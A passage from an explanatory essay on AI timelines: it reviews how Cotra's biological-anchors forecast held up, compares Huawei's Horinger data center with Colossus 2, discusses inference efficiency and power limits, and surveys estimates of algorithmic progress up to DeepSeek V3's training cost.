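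Yudkowsky also thought the forecast date was too late. If existing methods would need until the 2050s, researchers had decades to find something better, and they would use whichever method worked first. Alexander considered this argument stronger than the others, which mostly made Cotra's date more uncertain without moving it.

Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the report useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treated the date as a rough upper limit. If developers will be able to afford a brute-force approach by some year, transformative AI will probably exist by about then, and a better method would only bring it sooner. On this reading, the report makes a good case that transformative AI is likely this century, even if paradigm shifts occur.

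With this reply, the report's long-range conclusion still stands, but the report loses much of its value as a forecast. An upper limit of 2050 is compatible with transformative AI in 2030, so it does little to help a planner choose between those dates. Cotra had also used 2050 as her median, with as much probability after it as before, and Yudkowsky's argument about direction applies fully to a median.

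### How the inputs turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament whose questions overlapped with Cotra's inputs. The participants included 80 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events. Their answers and later estimates give two comparisons for her assumptions:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 (2022 revision) | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | 4.2 × 10¹⁸, already by 2023 |
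| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | about 2 years |
| Most expensive training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | about $400 million for GPT-4.5, released in 2025 |
| Time for spending on such runs to double | 2 years at first | 8.4 years | about 9 months |
| Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years, for image classification | 8 to 9 months |

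Some of the differences come from the wording. For example, the superforecasters gave retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for large buyers' discounts. But their spending forecasts were much too low. When Hadshar put their median answers into Cotra's model, the date moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they expected spending to grow so slowly.

Cotra's forecasts were good for the price of computation and for the size of the training budget by 2025. Her growth rate for spending after that year looks too low so far, although the slowdown she forecast could still come. She was furthest off on how fast algorithms would improve. Alexander's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), puts her assumed gain at 30% a year and the actual gain at 200%, a tripling every year. Over five years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 3.7 and 200% a year to a factor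 of 243.

She had warned readers that she had "spent the least time thinking about algorithmic progress". Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower trend because she expected progress to be harder on a broad goal than on one narrow test. Alexander argues that this adjustment was in the wrong direction, since researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on that test, while many remained at the frontier. Even the unadjusted trend, about 1.7 times a year, would have been too slow.

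The model also used a single fixed number for each growth rate. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, criticized this in a later analysis, with two more years of data than Cotra had. A model that gave each rate a range, as Cotra did for the computation requirement, would have put more probability on early dates. Cotra's model gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as the median that Alexander considers current.

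### Closing a million-fold gap

Suppose that training some future system takes a million times as much effective compute as the largest run so far. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, the gap closes in ln(1,000,000) / ln(g) years:

| What grows | Growth per year | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware price-performance only | 1.3× | 53 |
| Hardware price-performance only, at the faster recent rate | 1.43× | 39 |
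| Price-performance, spending and algorithms, at Cotra's rates after 2025 | about 2.4× | 16 |
| Physical training computation (3.6×) and algorithms (3×), as in Alexander's retrospective | 10.7× | 6 |
| Physical training computation (5×) and algorithms (3×) | 15× | 5 |

Cheaper chips therefore account for a fairly small part of the growth. The increase of 10.7× a year is about 3.4 doublings, of which roughly 0.5 comes from cheaper hardware, 1.6 from better algorithms, and 1.3 from larger budgets and longer training runs.

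All these figures assume that the rates stay constant, that gains in algorithms and in physical computation multiply without overlapping, and that the requirement is a million times the starting point. The five-year figure also assumes that spending on a run grows by a factor of about 960. Growth of 5× a year multiplies physical computation by about 3,700 in 5.1 years, and hardware that improves 1.3× a year provides a factor of only 3.8. Spending has to provide the rest, so a run that costs $400 million at the start would cost about $385 billion at the end.

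For comparison, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) puts capital spending by the whole AI sector at about $600 billion in 2026. If training budgets stopped growing at the start, cheaper hardware and better algorithms would take about ten years to close the gap, assuming algorithms kept improving at the same pace without larger experiments.

Wiblin reports that the cost of a given amount of computation fell by about 30% a year over the past decade, so a dollar bought 1.43 times as much each year, slightly more than the example's 1.3. But between December 2025 and July 2026, the price of renting an H100 rose by 50%, even though newer and better chips were on sale. Wiblin attributes this to demand for AI agents growing faster than the supply of chips, although the world's available computing power was tripling every year. Models improved over those months even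 though computation became more expensive by this measure.

The example's 5× a year for training computation is now probably too high. Epoch AI's long-run trend is 4 to 5 times a year, but *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) cites estimates of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, more than 10²⁶ for GPT-4.5 and only 5 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out almost two and a half years after GPT-4, so on these figures the training computation of OpenAI's main models grew by less than 1.5 times a year. One company's releases don't establish the industry's trend, but they show that a developer can produce a better model without a larger training run.

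### Did the framework fail, or only its inputs?

Alexander thinks the framework was sound but one input made the forecast badly wrong. Progress since 2020 has come largely from more computation, and improvements in method have behaved much like a multiplier on it, as Cotra assumed. He cites John Crox, who in 2025 updated a model that the researcher Tom Davidson had based on Cotra's and got a date of about 2030.

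The recalculation gives weaker support than it seems to. Faster growth in computation and algorithms only moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from reducing the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. Crox based that reduction on a judgment that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, a figure he called hard to ground in data. The revised forecast therefore depended partly on an estimate that didn't come from biology.

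*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method failed. Nematodes account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, which the post takes as a sign that the estimates had become irrelevant to building AI. Alexander had already argued in his retrospective that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the most plausible one alone would give nearly the same date. But the average and the most plausible anchor could agree and both be wrong. Nobody has trained a transformative system, so the retrospectives can test Cotra's growth rates but not her estimate of how much computation such a system needs.

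The post also counts inference-time scaling (more computation per answer) as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It lets developers improve results without the larger training runs that Cotra's forecast depends on. Alexander thinks it is too small to count as a paradigm shift on a scale of many orders of magnitude. He seems right that it doesn't explain the main error, since Cotra's estimated rate of algorithmic progress was already too low before models using inference-time scaling appeared in 2024. Still, a forecast that tracks only training computation will miss these gains.

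Evidence about the horizon is easier to find. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word, which is about as short a horizon as training can have, yet the best of them now often complete software tasks that take a skilled person 12 to 24 hours. This favours Cotra's short-horizon anchor over the longer ones, at least for programming. (Alexander draws nearly the opposite conclusion, that the anchor based on seconds is ruled out, but he is comparing the length of the tasks a model can do with the length of the examples it learned from.)

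Later forecasts have kept Cotra's use of effective compute but mostly dropped the comparisons with biology. The AI Futures Model, described in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), forecast the arrival of an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model's original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would require. This method replaces a guess about brains with measurements of existing models, but the forecaster still has to decide how long a time horizon an Automated Coder needs.

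## Electricity and chips: Huawei's Horinger data center and AI output per watt

Developers can buy more computation only if chips and the electricity to run them are available. China has abundant electricity, but US export controls limit its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. If energy were the main limit on AI, China's largest data centers should be able to keep up with America's.

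In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is among the largest sites in China, where they found only two others that probably match or slightly exceed it.

### Estimating capacity from satellite images

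Cottier and Bye started with the cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so the number, type and size of the cooling units outside a building indicate how much power the computers inside can draw. Four buildings at Horinger had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Cottier and Bye left out a third zone of the campus, which has almost identical buildings but few cooling towers, because AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in a given space as the industry average and so need more cooling.

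They then looked for signs that the buildings were running. One image shows what appears to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and in another the fans have coloured "ghosts", which indicate that the blades were moving. They found three of the four buildings working and expected the fourth to start by December 2026.

To estimate which chips were inside, they used Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's chip sales and assumed that chips enter use four months after sale. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. They rated a 910C at 0.76 of an H100 and estimated that the working buildings held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

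The figures for Colossus 2 are firmer because SpaceX disclosed chip numbers and power in an investor filing. Even at the top of its range, Horinger would have only 13% of Colossus 2's capacity.

### Fewer chips, and less computation per watt

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives the site's working computers 170 megawatts. That is well below what the cooling could support, partly because Epoch AI assumes that only about 76% of the racks are in use, the reported rate for the surrounding district. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) has the corresponding numbers for the American site. Dividing one set by the other separates the causes of the gap:

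| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Colossus 2 compared with Horinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity, in H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 | 13.7× |
| Chips | about 113,000 | about 440,000 | 3.9× |
| Capacity per chip | 0.72 | 2.5 | 3.5× |
| Power for computers | 170 MW | 946 MW | 5.6× |
| Capacity per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 2.5× |

Colossus 2 has nearly four times as many chips as Horinger, and each chip does three and a half times as much computation. Each also uses more power, so Colossus 2 does about two and a half times as much computation per megawatt. This last figure comes mostly from chip specifications, not from measurements by Epoch AI at the sites, so it leaves out any difference in how well the two companies' software uses the chips.

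With unlimited electricity but the same chips, Horinger would still have 81,000 H100-equivalents. If its chips were as efficient as Nvidia's, it could run about 200,000 H100-equivalents on the same 170 megawatts, or 18% of Colossus 2's total. If it had as many chips as Colossus 2, all of them 910Cs, it would reach 30% of that total and need some 660 megawatts, which is less than Colossus 2 uses now.

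Huawei can make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system joins 384 of the 910C chips and does almost twice as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 system, according to SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. A country with spare electricity can power such systems, as long as it has the chips. But Huawei had sold only 907,000 of the 910C by the end of March 2026. A data center with all of them would have the computing power of about 690,000 H100s, 62% of Colossus 2's.

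Limited production explains much of the shortage. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. The full report behind their summary attributes this to a lack of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. By then, the weakness of each chip will start to matter more than the supply of memory.

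Horinger therefore shows that abundant energy isn't enough, though one pair of sites can't show that energy never matters. A gap in computing capacity also doesn't translate directly into a gap in capability. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States. Yet Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the most capable open model on the Epoch Capabilities Index when Epoch AI used the model in a 2026 study of computing shortages.

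### When a site's power is fixed

Suppose a company can get all the chips it wants but can draw only 1 gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) from the grid. Cooling and other overheads use some of that power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes by default that a site run by a company such as Google or Amazon draws up to 1.2 watts in total for each watt its computers use. At 1.2 watts, the computers get about 833 megawatts.

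With 833 megawatts, a data center could support about 980,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's efficiency, but only about 400,000 at Horinger's. To match Colossus 2, Huawei would need either a connection of about 2.5 gigawatts at Horinger or chips that do two and a half times as much computation per joule.

In a 100-day training run at half of peak speed, the efficient site would perform about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP and the other about 1.7 × 10²⁷. Both totals are far above the estimated 10²⁶ or so for GPT-4.5. A gigawatt is therefore enough for a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, even with inefficient chips, but chip efficiency determines how much larger the run can be.

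The owner can also replace the chips as better ones come out. Epoch AI's data show the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware improving by about 40% a year. At that rate, new chips would do about 2.7 times as much computation on the same power connection after three years. Replacing them would be expensive, though. Colossus 2 cost about $38 million per megawatt, and if chips make up most of that, a company would probably have to spend most of it again.

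### How much of the growth came from efficiency

The world's total AI computing capacity has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If the typical chip improved at the same 40% a year as the leading ones, the power behind that capacity must have grown by about 2.4 times a year. Two narrower sets of figures, in which Epoch AI estimated power separately, give a similar split:

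| | Growth in computing power per year | Growth in electrical power per year | Implied growth in computation per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI chips since 2022 | 3.3× | 2.4× (inferred) | 1.4× (assumed) |
| OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 | about 4× | 3× | 1.3× |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019 to 2025 | 2.5× | 2× | 1.25× |

The OpenAI figures come from Epoch AI's study of who uses the world's AI chips, and the supercomputer figures come from its survey of more than 500 machines. Measured in doublings, better efficiency accounted for 20% to 30% of the growth in every row. The rest came from running more chips and giving each chip more power.

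Over four years at these rates, total computing capacity grows about 119-fold. Extra power contributes a factor of 31 and efficiency a factor of 3.8, so without the efficiency gains, the same capacity would need nearly four times as much electricity.

New AI computing capacity rose about sixfold in 2023, but its growth has slowed since. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has since grown by about 2.5 times a year. Bogaart and colleagues mention signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

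### Memory, communication and the Inference Performance Index

All these figures measure arithmetic, but a chip running a finished model is often limited by how fast it can read from memory. A language model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters for each token. An H100 reads about 3.35 terabytes a second, so it takes 15 milliseconds to read a model with 50 billion parameters stored in 50 gigabytes. The arithmetic for one token, about 100 billion operations, takes only 0.05 milliseconds at the chip's peak 8-bit speed. If the chip serves a single user, its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

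Operators reduce this waste by handling many requests together, so that one pass through the model can produce a token for each user. But each request needs its own working record of the text so far. As an AI agent reads files and tries things out, its record gets very long, so a few agents can fill a chip's memory. A large model also has to be split among several chips, which exchange partial results for every token. Slow links between them leave the chips idle again.

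Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index compares chips on this kind of work. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index rates Nvidia's GB300 at about 25 times an H100's capacity on agent tasks, though the GB300 does only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per second. Part of the difference comes from the links between chips. Chips of the same generation have about 1.9 times the capacity when Nvidia connects them in groups of 72 instead of eight.

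Li estimates that global capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If the chips' arithmetic per watt improved by 40%, their power use rose about 1.9-fold and agent capacity per watt rose about 2.5-fold. Trends in FLOP per joule would then leave out a large part of the improvement. However, the estimate depends on modelled workloads, and a mix of short questions would give a smaller gain because it puts less strain on memory.

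Output per watt also depends on how long users are willing to wait. In November 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that runs shared hardware tests, published results for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin system with 72 chips. With 1,536 requests at once, the system produced about 49,000 tokens a second in total, or 32 for each user, and the slowest tenth of users waited more than nine seconds for the first token. With five requests at once, the first token arrived almost immediately and each user got 161 tokens a second, but the total was only about 800 tokens a second, roughly one-sixtieth as much.

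Sellers can choose the test setting that favors their hardware. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that in Nvidia's own tests, Vera Rubin produced "up to" 30 times as much agent output per megawatt as the GB300. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports a gain of more than tenfold over the previous generation on the MLCommons test. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, tries to settle such comparisons with a measure called Agents per Megawatt. The test replays recorded coding work and counts how many agents a system can serve at once, per megawatt of measured power, while still answering each one fast enough.

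Software can raise output per watt without new chips. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius ran 512 coding-agent sessions on a server with eight Nvidia chips. When they kept the agents' working records in shared storage, the server produced 3.7 times as many tokens per chip-hour because it no longer had to reprocess the same material. WEKA sells such storage, so the test probably shows the benefit at its best.

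### Correct answers per watt

Producing more tokens per watt is useful only if the answers are good, so *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) divides a model's accuracy by the power it draws. The study tested more than 20 models small enough to run on a personal computer, using eight kinds of chip and one million real questions that each needed a single reply. Between 2023 and 2025, accuracy per watt for the best combination of model and chip rose by a factor of 5.3. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

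Chips account for a gain of 1.7 times in two years, or about 30% a year, which is close to the rates for data centers. The models account for a larger share, which does not come from electronics, so a forecaster who tracked only operations per joule would have missed most of the gain.

The measure is still a poor guide to the limits of what AI can do. A model that scores 60% on 20 watts gets 3 points per watt, so it ranks above one that scores 90% on 45 watts and gets 2, even though the second model answers many questions that the first can't. A watt is a rate of energy use, so the ratio also ignores how long each answer takes. The study does show that abilities spread to smaller machines. The share of the questions that the best local model could handle rose from 23% to 71% over the two years.

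Google engineers reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to Gemini, the company's AI assistant, used 0.24 watt-hours, as measured in Google's own data centers. They counted the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, idle machines kept in reserve, and cooling. Counting only busy AI chips would have given 0.10 watt-hours. The median had fallen 33-fold in a year, mostly because of changes to the models and software.

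The median figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt leaves out the energy used to train the model, carry data over the internet and run the user's device. It also covers only text and is a poor guide to the energy used by the longest and most demanding requests. At that rate, a 1-gigawatt site could answer 100 billion prompts a day. Nvidia's Koparkar cites data showing that agent work takes 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. If energy use rises in proportion, the site could handle fewer than 7 billion agent requests a day.

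### Power as a brake before 2030

The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 projects that, under governments' stated policies, data centers will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about twice the 485 they used in 2025. AI accounts for about three quarters of the increase. The agency reports that slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging hold back growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids can support, and the agency expects that some will never be built.

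The projection implies much slower growth in computation than in recent years. If AI used a fifth of data centers' electricity in 2025, adding three quarters of the projected increase would multiply AI's electricity use fivefold by 2030, or about 1.4 times a year. With chips improving by 40% a year, computing capacity would grow about 1.9 times a year instead of 3.3 (or about 2.2 times if AI used only a tenth of the electricity in 2025). Efficiency would then account for around half of the growth, up from about a quarter, so operations per joule would be more useful for forecasting than they are now.

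But the agency's projection assumes present policies, and AI companies have so far found power quickly. Workers began clearing land next to Colossus 2's first building in February 2025, and by June 2026 the site had 946 megawatts of computing equipment. Its owner avoided the wait for a grid connection by installing gas turbines across the state border in Mississippi. Since August 2024 the computing power of the world's largest AI site has doubled about every seven months, according to Epoch AI, and Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028.

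Companies can also afford expensive electricity. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and with a generous allowance for cooling, Colossus 2 would use about $1.2 billion of electricity a year. The site cost $35.8 billion, or about $9 billion a year if the equipment lasts four years. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the total annual cost by little more than a tenth, whereas leaving the site idle for a year would waste $9 billion. A company will therefore pay for generators, batteries or a remote site before it accepts a long delay.

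Such shortcuts burden the neighbours and carry legal risks for the company. The civil-rights organization NAACP and two environmental groups sued in April 2026, saying that the turbines ran without permits. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, counted 59 turbines in satellite images from mid-May. When the NAACP asked a court for an emergency order to shut them down, the company replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. A court order could therefore make power the immediate limit, at least at that site.

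A shortage of computing capacity could also arrive before a shortage of electricity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* says one is likely soon if present trends continue, especially for agents with long working records. It predicts that access to the best models will become more expensive and that everyday users will move to smaller, cheaper ones. It doesn't expect those users to lose abilities they already have, because efficiency is improving fast enough for small models to catch up quickly with today's best.

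## Computation needed for a fixed result: progress in training methods

Small models can catch up with larger ones partly because researchers keep finding ways to train a model to a given level with less computation. Cotra's forecast was furthest off on the speed of this progress, and estimates of it still range from a 1.6-fold to about a 60-fold reduction in required computation per year among those listed below.

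### From image recognition to language models

Cotra's assumption came from *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI. They used the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, as the fixed level. They then trained later designs from public code and counted the operations each one needed to match it. By 2019 the best design needed 1/44 of AlexNet's computation, which gives the 16-month halving time that Cotra started from. That design needed 1/22 as many passes through the training images and did half as much arithmetic on each pass.

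The measured gain is sensitive to small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

Hernandez and Brown also thought that their method missed most progress. It measures improvement only after some system has reached a given level of performance, so it leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. They suggested that DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, could easily have needed 1,000 times more computation than AlphaGo to reach the same level at Go. Nobody built a DQN that large, so charts of falling training computation don't include this saving.

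*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses statistics instead of retraining. For 231 models from 2012 to 2023, it records the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), the amount of training text and the error in predicting the next word in standard texts. It then fits a scaling law, a formula that relates this error to parameters and training text. In the paper's version, each parameter and each word of training text count for more in later models, by factors that grow exponentially with time. Training computation is roughly proportional to parameters times text, so multiplying the two factors gives the gain in algorithmic efficiency.

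In the best fit, the computation needed to reach a given error halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. Extended from 2014 to 2023, the trend implies a total reduction of about 22,000 times. Physical computation grew about a millionfold over the same period, and Ho and colleagues attributed 60% to 95% of the models' improvement to that growth.

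They had doubts about the 22,000 figure themselves, since nothing in their data directly showed a gain of even 10,000. The fit also assumes that every developer has equally good methods at any given date. Ho later called this "clearly false" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, and accepted a critic's argument that the true growth might be up to nine times slower.

### Taking the improvements apart

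If methods improved 22,000-fold, it should be possible to name the inventions responsible. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained a small modern transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They then replaced one component at a time, such as the method for tracking word order or the rule for adjusting the model's parameters, with an older version and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same error.

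Most of the components each reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Combined with the switch from the earlier LSTM (long short-term memory) design to transformers, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Gundlach and colleagues could not test everything, so they added published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. This raised the total to only 76, leaving a factor of about 290 unexplained.

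They found most of it by repeating the comparison at different sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. In their fits, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks in proportion to C^−0.093 for transformers and C^−0.067 for LSTMs, where C is training computation. If a transformer's training computation grows tenfold, an LSTM's must therefore grow by a factor of 10^(0.093/0.067), or about 24, to reduce that part of the error by the same proportion.

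Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training run in 2023:

| Change | Saving at 2023 scale | Share of the total, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

At 10¹⁶ FLOP, better training methods might have cut the computation needed for a fixed result by a total factor of only about 20. Under Moore's law, hardware improves by an estimated factor of 32 in ten years, so a researcher with a small budget may have gained less from better methods than from better chips.

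The 3,360 figure is extrapolated from LSTM runs that used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP to runs 100,000 times larger. Varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes the original 22,000. More careful tuning might also have improved the LSTMs. The experiments are therefore better evidence of where the gains came from than of their total size.

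### When spending looks like better methods

Suppose a developer uses 2023 methods for two training runs, one of 10¹⁶ FLOP and one of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. The second run uses 1.3 million times as much computation, and its efficiency advantage over an LSTM is 168 times as large (3,360-fold instead of 20-fold). Anyone who measures progress against LSTMs will count that factor of 168 as algorithmic progress, even though it came from using the same methods with more computation.

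The rate of progress depends on what the new models are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, all built in the same way. They calculate that the models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, because they assume that the advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two.

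*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by the research organization Forethought, estimates how much smaller the efficiency gain would have been if training computation had not grown. Using figures from an earlier version of the same study, it gives a gain of 21,400 times with the actual growth in computation and 155 times at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP. At constant computation, the computation needed for a fixed result halves about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the gain still comes from one change, the switch to transformers. Forethought also cites work suggesting that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with scale. If so, even more of the historical trend depended on growth in computation.

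The transformer still mattered, because a developer who had spent the same money on LSTMs would have gained far less. The gain required both the invention and the money, so there is no correct way to divide the credit between them. But we can't assume that the historical rate of progress would continue if computation stopped growing, which matters for models of automated AI research.

### Catching up at 60 times a year

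Much higher estimates come from measuring how quickly the training computation needed to match an earlier model falls. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, does this for models released between 2023 and 2025. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, the post draws a line through the models that reached that score with less training computation than any before them. The slope of the line is the rate of progress at that score.

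The slopes range from 2.1 times a year at one score to about 30,000 at another. The average, weighted by the author's judgment, is nearly 60 times a year, and the median is 16. The author expected 20 times for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200.

A critic of the post took the spread as a sign that the method is unreliable. The critic also suspected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, drove the result, because their developers were widely believed to have used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Any later model that matched either one would then seem to show a large gain in efficiency. The author reran the analysis without the two models and got an average of 44 and the same median of 16, and the critic withdrew the objection about them.

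Other objections are harder to answer with a rerun. Developers may tune newer models to the benchmarks, or train them on text that contains the questions. Newer models also often reason at length before answering, which moves part of the computation from training to use. Still, the two sides' estimates ended up fairly close. The critic agreed that 3 times a year is too low an estimate for catching up, and the critic's forecast for the year to September 2026 implied that the computation needed would fall by a factor of about 13.

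Catching up is fast partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of a model called BERT with 3% of the training computation. The 3% excludes the computation used to train BERT, though DistilBERT could not have been made without it.

### Better algorithms or better data?

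Steven Byrnes, one of Cannell's critics, thinks that the term "algorithmic progress" covers too many different things. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, separates five of them:

- Changes to the core learning method. Apart from the transformer and the correction to the balance between size and text, he guesses that these have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30% a year.
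- Techniques that let models handle long texts. He considers them very important but can't put a number on them.
- Engineering that gets more out of particular chips. This can save a lot at first, but it has a ceiling, since no program can use more than 100% of a chip.
- Better training data, which includes material written by paid experts and the output of stronger models.
- Changes that add abilities instead of saving computation, such as training on human feedback or the ability to handle images.

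Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and his numbers are rough guesses. One of his readers objected to the last category because a small model with such training can match a much larger one without it, which also saves computation.

Byrnes tested his account on nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. The cost of training fell about 600-fold in seven years, from about $43,000 for GPT-2 to $73 for nanochat. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, engineering for 2.5 and better data for 8. Because he chose these factors to multiply to 600, they show only that his account is possible.

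Byrnes's breakdown also shows a risk of double counting. Suppose a company gets 60% of its chips' peak speed, buys more chips, and finds that slow connections have cut this to 40%. If its engineers then restore the 60%, they make training 1.5 times as efficient. But an estimate that already counts the new chips at 60% includes that gain, so multiplying by 1.5 would count it twice. Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included gains of this sort when he estimated algorithmic progress at a factor of about 4 per year.

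In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) proposed that data matters most, as a judgment from experience. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took a public training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the different combinations. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest text reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0 and the newest recipe by a factor of 3.7. The two savings overlap, so together they reduced computation by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year, well below the 44 that multiplying them would give.

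Patel and Han think work on the models helped mainly by making larger training runs possible, since long runs on many chips tend to become unstable or run out of memory. Their own runs stopped at 10¹⁹ FLOP and were too small to show this. They also suspect that careful selection of text helps small models more than large ones, which have room to learn from material of mixed quality.

The estimates now look less contradictory, because they measure different things:

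| Source | Fall in computation per year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) | Predicting the next word, 2012 to 2023 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | The same period, counting known inventions as training runs grow |
| Patel and Han | 1.6× | Easy benchmarks, 2019 to 2025, with small training runs |
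| MIRI | 16× to 60× | Catching up with existing models, 2023 to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | Ho's best guess in 2026, including training after the initial stage |

Ho's guess of 10 times a year covers reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, for which developers publish few figures. He described the evidence as "pretty shoddy" and said his number might change from day to day.

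### What DeepSeek saved, and what it did with the savings

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model whose low reported training cost attracted wide attention. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the final training at 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, that comes to $5.576 million.

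The figure is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The initial training took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly a third of an H100's peak. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) separately uses standard formulas to estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours.

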